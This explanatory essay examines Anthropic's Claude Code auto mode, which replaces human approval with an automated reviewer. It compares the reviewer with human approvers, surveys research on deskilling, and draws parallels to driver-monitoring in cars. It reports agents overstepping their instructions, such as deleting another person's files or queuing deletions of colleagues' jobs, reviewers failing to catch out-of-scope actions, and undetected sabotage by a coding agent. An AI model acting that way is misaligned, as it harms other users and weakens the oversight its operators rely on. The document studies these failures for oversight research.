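Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer that checks the agent's actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without going through the reviewer, because reading changes nothing and programmers can check the edits afterwards. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. Auto mode also suspends any broad rules users have set to allow all shell commands or all Python programs, so that the reviewer checks those too.

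The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of web pages, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. But this also means that if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

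The reviewer checks each action against more than 20 rules, then looks for exceptions and for the user's permission. The rules cover actions such as irreversibly deleting data, turning off security logs, searching for passwords and skipping safety checks on shared systems. An action does not count as permitted just because it relates to the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

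Some actions stay blocked even when the user asks for them. For example, the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own absolute bans.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is available, it stops the session.

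The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

Adding the second stage also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

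The test had only 52 cases, so a rate of 17% means about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the test.

### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous and 9,980 are safe. The table applies Anthropic's measured rates to these invented numbers. The results are averages, so they include fractions of an action.

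| Who checks | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer, first stage only | 18.7 | 1.3 | 848 |
| Reviewer, both stages | 16.6 | 3.4 | 40 |
| Person, at the testers' average rate | 2.7 | 17.3 | Not reported |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 1.0 | 19.0 | Not reported |

The second stage prevents about 808 false alarms but lets through about two more dangerous actions. The full system blocks roughly 57 actions, of which about 17, or three in ten, are dangerous. If only two of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the system would still block about 40 safe ones, and only about one in 25 blocked actions would be dangerous.

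A person who read and understood every command would stop all 20. Anthropic accepts this and says that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression". The reviewer is a big improvement for people who click through prompts or have turned them off. The table also counts all dangerous actions equally, although deleting one customer database could do more harm than the other 19 actions combined.

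### Testing the case for replacing approval

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers can leave it running. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) promotes auto mode by reporting that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, but it does not explain a difference as large as 89% against 13.6%. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and another AI company, Perplexity, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

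The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when a wrong approval could harm their own work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they pay more attention to prompts at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, but they cast doubt on 13.6% as an estimate for programmers protecting their own company's data.

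Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users were not randomly assigned to manual approval. One engineer told Vorwerck that he normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they involve riskier work, and the comparison will make manual approval look worse than it is.

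A clearly dangerous command is also an easier test for the reviewer than a vague request. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which they deliberately left some limit unclear, such as which files the agent could delete. The system let through 81% of the out-of-scope actions. Some got through because agents could get the same result by editing project files, which the reviewer does not check. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did check. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different tasks.

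Later in 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on three companies' products in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The automated reviewers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's reviewer approved the smallest share, 13 of 24, but it also blocked 37% of permitted actions. When the researchers gave it the same 24 actions two more times, it approved 10 and then 16.

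In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the share of these actions that the three reviewers missed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents redid the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

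A user who asks an agent to delete old files usually knows whose files they mean, so an attentive user has information that the reviewer lacks. The study did not include human approvers, so it can't show how many would have noticed the mistake, but it suggests that a user can prevent many mistakes by stating the limits before work begins.

Many reviewers, like human approvers, struggle to judge commands whose text hides their effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues built an alternative that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then shows a separate AI model what changed. They tested it on ordinary-looking tools that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. The method works only when the effects stay inside the copy, so it can't undo an email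 that a command sends.

The software developer Simon Willison responded on his weblog the day after Anthropic published its results. He agrees that people tire of constantly confirming actions and that auto mode is better than asking them to approve every one. But he notes that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic reported very good results from attacks simulated by outside firms it had commissioned, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data and tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage even when the reviewer makes a mistake.

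### Is machine review human oversight?

Anthropic describes the reviewer as "a substitute for a human approver", which seems right. A machine reviewer may prevent more harm than a distracted person would, but meaningful human oversight requires a person. Someone whose data the agent might delete may still be better off with the more accurate check.

People keep some control in auto mode because they can write rules, answer the agent's questions and stop a session. But the reviewer largely determines which actions they hear about. In the example above, the user might hear about some of the 57 blocked actions, but the three or four dangerous ones that the reviewer allowed would go ahead without human approval.

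*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop". A user who relies only on the reviewer's warnings does not meet this standard, but one who also reads the agent's logs might. Few people seem to do this, as only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they logged or audited agent actions.

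Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control is more favourable to machine review, because it does not require anyone to be watching when the AI acts. A reviewer that reliably responded to the user's reasons could be part of a system under meaningful human control. The experiments with vague requests show that current reviewers often cannot do this, because nobody has told them what the user's reasons are.

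Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Some customers already work this way. One engineer in Vorwerck's account checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and another has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. These users see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one, so they may do better than Anthropic's testers.

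But high stakes alone do not seem to make people careful. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

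## Does delegating reduce the ability to step in?

A developer who approves a command without reading it is unwilling to check it at that moment, but may still be able to judge it. A bad scare might make them willing again. However, a user who has lost the ability to intervene will fail even when alert and keen to help.

That ability has four parts. The user has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, act before the harm is done, and have the skill to put the task right. If each part depends on the ones before it, the chance of a successful intervention is a product:

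P(success) = P(notices) × P(understands, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having understood) × P(has the skill, having acted in time)

A user who manages each of the four parts 80% of the time therefore succeeds only about 41% of the time. Delegation could weaken any of the parts, and the evidence differs a good deal between them.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, makes the classic argument that automation leaves operators less able to supervise it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then watches a machine that usually works and takes over when it doesn't, and so has had little practice for the hardest cases.

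Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Yet by the time operators have to step in, something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so they need to be more skilled than average.

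Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone responding to an alarm has no time for that. Operators can't keep track by watching constantly either, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

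Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene. She drew on earlier studies and experience of plants, and did not run an experiment. She also warned that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Many programmers who supervise AI agents today learned to code without them, so current studies may understate how much delegating reduces the ability to step in.

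### Noticing and understanding

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent delivered code with a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got with the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

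| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Checked for a different kind of mistake | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most failures came before participants had produced any evidence of a defect. If everyone who produced such evidence had fixed the defect, the number fixed would have risen only from 28 to 37. Participants also had little sense of when they had failed. In 79% of the cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

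Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The experiment shows that people often oversee an agent badly, but not that delegating made them worse at oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote the code by hand or checked a coworker's code.

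*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends watching agents while they work, on the grounds that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch their errors. But nobody can read everything even one agent writes as it appears. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for coding agents, against about 5 for an adult reader. Developers also now often run several agents. Of the 14 experienced users Long and colleagues interviewed, eight typically ran three sessions at once. Some said they had failed to notice when an agent stalled or was waiting for an answer.

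Long and colleagues then built tools to help with this, including a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which need attention. They tested these on 16 developers, who each worked for up to 20 minutes with the tools and 20 without, in varying order. The ratings below are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Without the tools | With the tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
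| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first two improvements were large, and the last two could easily be due to chance. Participants got more done and ran about one more agent at a time, but did not feel better able to correct them. Some said that piecing together each agent's progress by hand had kept them familiar with the code, and one described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation".

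The same people worked both with and without the tools, so the study is reasonable evidence that the tools caused the better ratings for noticing. It is weaker evidence about oversight itself, because the researchers did not test whether participants could find mistakes. They also did not vary the number of agents, so the results cannot show how much attention each extra agent requires. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research more broadly for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or on theory.

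A person can be told about a problem and still not understand it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Acting in time

The best causal evidence that sharing control with a machine impairs people comes from a simple task. In *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025) had participants press a key with a certain force and stop pressing when a signal appeared. In one condition, stopping was entirely up to them. In another, they knew that an AI would stop for them most of the time. When the AI failed to stop, they stopped more slowly than when they alone were responsible. The experiment had 40 participants, according to the preprint, *Sharing control with a machine impairs human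 response inhibition*.

Patrick Bissett told the podcast Remaining Human that nearly every participant slowed down, although they had nothing else to look at and were still pressing the key, so inattention probably doesn't explain the delay. The researchers controlled who was responsible for stopping, so they can attribute the delay to sharing control. But the experiment does not show that people stayed slower after they stopped sharing control.

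A machine's presence alone does not seem to cause the effect. In a related stopping task, *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control* found that a human partner impaired people's ability to stop but a humanoid robot did not. The expectation that something else would stop for them probably slowed Bissett's participants.

Some cars drive themselves until they reach their limits, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions also have a long tail of slow drivers, so a car that allows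 only enough time for the average driver will leave many others too little.

Some cars don't give even an average driver enough time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations their systems couldn't handle. When the cars drifted out of their lane, they warned the driver only about half a second before crossing the line.

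Drivers also first move the wheel well before they understand the situation. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, people who watched videos of a three-lane road needed 7 to 20 seconds before they could reproduce the positions of the other cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and over 600 metres in 20. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes drivers who managed to brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision.

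Takeover studies measure how long drivers need to take back control, but they often can't show how much automation has reduced the ability to step in, because a driver who has been steering all along has no takeover to compare. Liang and colleagues also note that simulator results can differ substantially from those in real cars. The studies do show that mentally demanding activities tend to lengthen takeover time. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025) reports that conversation about driving helped people take over promptly, but made almost no difference when they were also busy with a demanding task.

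AI agents are often easier to stop safely than cars. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that an operator can shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that someone has to stabilise. An agent that is sorting mail can stop at any point and wait for hours while its owner works out what happened, so a working stop button matters far more than a quick reaction. An agent that has moved half the records from one database to another may leave both unusable if it stops there, so its owner must be able to finish the move or reverse it.

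### Losing a skill and never learning it

Researchers find it hard to study whether AI use erodes existing skill, because they need to test people without AI after those people have worked with it for some time. They can do this in colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen and hospitals record what doctors find with and without it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI. In that study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies done in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done in the three months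 after.

A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study shows a decline over time and cannot establish its cause. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, for example. The doctors may also have sent different kinds of patients for examination without AI once they had a choice.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

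| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

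The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not measurably helped these doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase. Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

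The causal evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All of them had to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them, and then take a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks either.

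The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The gap is bad for oversight because someone who supervises a coding agent needs to find errors more than to type code quickly.

Participants were randomly assigned, so access to the assistant probably caused the lower scores. But the scores reflect a failure to gain a new skill rather than the loss of an existing one. The quiz immediately followed about half an hour of work, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have caught up later. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents require less thought from the user, but they did not test this.

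### Ways of using AI that preserve ability

The averages don't show how widely results varied among people who used the same assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
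| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it do all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

The people in the first three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. Those in the top two rows had the assistant write code, as full delegators did, but then used the assistant to check their own understanding. However, the groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable people may have scored well whichever approach they took. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across other experiments, in which people often do better with AI and then no better, or worse, without it. The outcome depends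 heavily on how they interact with the AI. The paper does not present this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

AI can also be part of good training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who first trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so it can't rule out that the AI-trained doctors were more skilled to begin with.

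Some skills may not be worth keeping. Bissett said on Remaining Human that it would not be so bad if people stopped learning to drive once cars could do everything themselves. Losing the skill is a problem while the manufacturer still counts on the driver to step in. Similarly, a programmer who uses an AI agent can safely forget the exact spelling of a command if the agent always gets it right, but should still be able to tell whether the command deletes anything if they have to approve it.

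Practice may also make people better supervisors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants learned how their first three solutions had done before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Some had begun to suspect a trap, and that suspicion may not last outside a laboratory. In the study by Long and colleagues, eight developers used the planning tools first and then worked without them. Six of the eight said they applied what they had learned to the later work, for instance by asking which tasks would change the same files.

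This improvement came from feedback or instruction. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents alone made no measurable difference. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, which could reflect growing skill, but its records do not show whether those interruptions caught more mistakes.

### What to keep in practice

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or to give them a simulator. A user of an AI agent could do something similar and still keep most of the time saved. They would need to practise judging the work and recovering from mistakes, but not every step the agent performs.

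A café owner whose agent pays about 200 supplier invoices a month no longer needs to be quick at entering payments. But they do need to know roughly what each supplier charges, so that a doubled flour bill looks odd. Once a month, they could work through ten invoices by hand, matching each to what the café ordered and received, before looking at what the agent did, so that they form their own view first. None of the studies above measured how much practice is enough, so once a month is a guess.

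This would keep the skill alive, but it is a poor way to catch mistakes. If five of the 200 invoices were wrong, ten chosen at random would include a wrong one only about 23% of the time. The owner would do better to add checks aimed at particular mistakes, as the more successful programmers did. For example, the owner could give the agent an invoice and a credit note for the same amount and see whether it proposes to pay nothing.

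They should also rehearse for an emergency by using their phone to pause the agent, cancel a scheduled payment and withdraw the agent's access to the bank account. Summer Yue's agent was already deleting her mail when she learned that she could not stop it from her phone.

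## Does demand for convenience weaken oversight?

A user can practice stopping an agent and still fail to stop it if nothing prompts them to check on it. Many users would rather not be prompted. One worry is that this preference, shared by millions of customers, removes oversight that also protected other people.

The worry that demand for convenience weakens oversight depends on several steps. Users dislike friction, so companies compete to remove it. The low-friction setting becomes the default, even for people who never asked for it, and fewer people are in a position to notice harm. Any of these steps could fail. Users might accept interruptions that seem useful, companies might compete on safety instead, and people might change a default they dislike. The people who stop watching may also have noticed very little when they were supposed to be doing so.

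### How coding agents moved from asking to acting

Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative" and offered auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, as an option. About seven months later, sessions in most of Anthropic's apps normally started in auto mode.

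| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | Optional preview in Claude Code, for customers on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Optional for all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans |

Anthropic's stated reasons for auto mode fit the start of the chain. It wrote that it designed the feature to balance "users' desire not to be interrupted" with the need to avoid harmful actions. Martin Emde, who works on developer tools at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, had watched permission fatigue slow his team down, according to Vorwerck. Anthropic also reported that users accepted 93% of prompts in the spring and 97% by August, but it doesn't explain how it measured either number, so the rise may not be real.

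Users who hated prompts could already turn them off, so their dislike alone doesn't explain a new default. Anthropic first presented auto mode as a safer choice for people who had disabled every check, not for those who read each prompt carefully. In August it became the default for both groups. This step matters most for oversight because it extended a remedy meant for one group to all users.

Careful users can switch back to the old default. Anyone who had pinned a different default kept it, and others who had chosen one might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. But defaults mostly affect people who never open the settings, and those people probably know the least about what the old prompts were for.

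Other companies have made comparable changes. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which passes the final approval of riskier actions to a separate reviewing agent. The coding tool Cursor has an "auto-run" setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. According to Osmani, one result of approval fatigue is "permission laundering", in which tired users grant agents far broader access than the work needs. If so, a reviewer that lets users keep narrower permissions could be an improvement.

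Companies also compete on safety. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of how well its products and Codex resist hidden malicious instructions, and published the result, which favoured its own products. It has also stopped charging most individual users for the reviewer's extra computing, so they no longer save money by doing without it. Some products still ask for approval, as ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode did when researchers tested it in mid-2026. Not all companies are therefore rushing to ask users less often, although coding agents have moved in that direction.

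Anthropic moved more slowly with large organisations than with individuals. In August it left auto mode optional for them so that administrators could review the change, and in October it promised to email them before switching their default. This may be because such organisations have someone whose job is to answer for any damage.

The October extension is harder to justify from published evidence than the August one. Anthropic notes that its safety data come only from Claude Code, where mistakes are usually easier to undo than a sent email. It says it used what it learned there to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it has not published an equivalent experiment for products other than Claude Code.

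Demand for convenience has almost certainly left fewer people in a position to notice harm. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning. That review can catch bad code but comes too late to prevent a database from being deleted. Anthropic's internal records show that such harm would often fall on colleagues. In one session, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended other training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated reviewer blocked it. Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands that a typical user might well have let it through. Having fewer people in a position to notice harm therefore does not necessarily lead to more harm.

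### Who pays for the time saved

A user who skips a check saves all the time it would have taken, while other people may bear most of the damage. Take a bookkeeper whose agent sends 4,800 emails a year. Without checks, the agent will send one client's payroll file to another client twice a year. Each leak costs her £100 in apologies and lost goodwill and costs her clients £600. She values her time at £30 an hour. The table compares three ways of checking. Its numbers are invented except for the 5% in the second row, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused late in a session.

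| What she does | Cost of her time | Leaks prevented | Saved for her | Saved for her clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads every email for 10 seconds and catches half the leaks | £400 | 1 | £100 | £600 |
| Clicks "approve" after 3 seconds and catches 5% | £120 | 0.1 | £10 | £60 |
| Reads only the one in ten with an attachment and catches half | £40 | 1 | £100 | £600 |

If she reads everything, she and her clients together gain £300, but she herself loses £300. If the choice is hers, she will turn the prompts off, and her clients won't know. Critics of convenience have this situation in mind. If she would have clicked through the prompts without reading them, removing them saves £120 and costs everyone together £70, so they aren't worth keeping. If the software asks only about attachments, she has her own reasons to check, and her clients are as well protected as when she read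 everything.

Costs to others are therefore a reason to keep checks that work. They also suggest a remedy besides friction, which is to let the clients recover their £600 from the bookkeeper. Reading every email would then be worth £700 to her and cost £400.

### Attention warnings in cars

Driver assistance has a longer record of the same conflict. Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A camera or a steering-wheel sensor checks that the driver is doing so and warns them if not.

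When this arrangement fails, it can kill people who had no say in it. In early 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Three people in the other vehicles died, and both Ford drivers had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes.

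Drivers could satisfy the warnings without paying attention, because a brief glance at the road reset the timer that measured distraction. The system also couldn't tell a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of the road, so the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without setting off an alert.

Overreliance was not the only cause. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and driving at 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary car had been drinking. The two crashes show how unevenly the harm from inattention can fall, but not how often such crashes happen.

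The benefits of partial driving automation seem to go mostly to the driver. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited 2024 research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation and concluded that such systems are mainly a convenience. Another study that year found that drivers learn the timing of the warnings and do other things between them. Homendy said she keeps lane-centring off in her own car because "I will get distracted."

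Neither investigation shows that customers wanted weaker monitoring. Tesla offers better evidence of that demand and how a company responds to it. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, despite its name, requires constant supervision, and owners call its attention warnings "nags". On 31 December 2022, an owner suggested to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD should be able to turn off the reminder to hold the wheel. Musk replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan," according to Teslarati's *Tesla's removal of FSD 'steering wheel nag' gains NHTSA's attention*.

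CBT News reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered Tesla to describe changes that let Autopilot, its simpler system, run longer without such reminders. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 to make drivers using Autopilot pay more attention.

Tesla came under pressure again in May 2025, when an owner complained that he could not glance at the screen to change a song without getting a warning. Musk answered "You're right", and within days Tesla loosened the camera checks without mentioning it in the release notes. Singh recounts the exchange in *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9*, published on a website for Tesla enthusiasts. Musk had already said on an earnings call that the monitoring was too strict, so the complaint may have hastened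 a change that was coming anyway.

Singh gives the best argument for loosening the warnings. He says drivers who feared a penalty were switching FSD off to type in an address, steering by hand as they typed, and then switching it back on. If so, stricter warnings made them less safe. InsideEVs also reported complaints about alerts that came when drivers were fully focused on their surroundings. The update may have reduced false alarms or it may have reduced drivers' attention, and nobody outside Tesla has published crash data that would show which.

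At a shareholder meeting in late 2025, Musk said Tesla was almost ready to let people text while driving, "because that's really what people want to do". Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, notes that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, and that Musk's pay package includes a target of ten million active FSD subscriptions. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Rogelberg that letting drivers text would invalidate every safety assessment of the system, because those assessments assume the driver is watching. The same objection applies to extending an AI agent's default to new tasks.

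By then, NHTSA had asked Tesla about a feature that invited drowsy drivers to turn FSD on. Tanya Topka, who directs its defects office, wrote in 2025 that the feature could encourage the drivers least able to supervise FSD to rely on it too much. She also asked whether the feature was connected to Tesla's public promises of fewer "nags". A year later, the cars still showed the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*.

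*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep or otherwise disengaged in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Owners defeat the driver-monitoring camera with sunglasses, doll heads or a folded banknote. One owner who sleeps at the wheel told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." The videos can't show whether sleeping at the wheel has become more common, since people post what gets attention. But this owner is describing learned carelessness, and attributes it to the system becoming more reliable.

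European regulators acted before the product went on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority spent eighteen months assessing Tesla's FSD before approving it in April 2026, and drivers there must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch it on. Five more EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't judge how well it examined driver attention. The quiz may also have little effect on drivers who know the rules but no longer care about them.

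The evidence from cars supports most of the steps from demand for convenience to weaker oversight. Owners complained, Tesla relaxed its checks, and some drivers stopped supervising. Regulators can reverse this process. In 2023, one with the power to investigate defects and press for recalls got Tesla to tighten its checks. No agency has comparable powers over a mail agent's approval settings.

### Satisfied users as a guide to design

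Companies that remove friction can point to happy customers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested how far such approval can be trusted. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

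Action distortion is the form closest to delegation. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner, appeared to send the messages unchanged, and then came back for the next instruction. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

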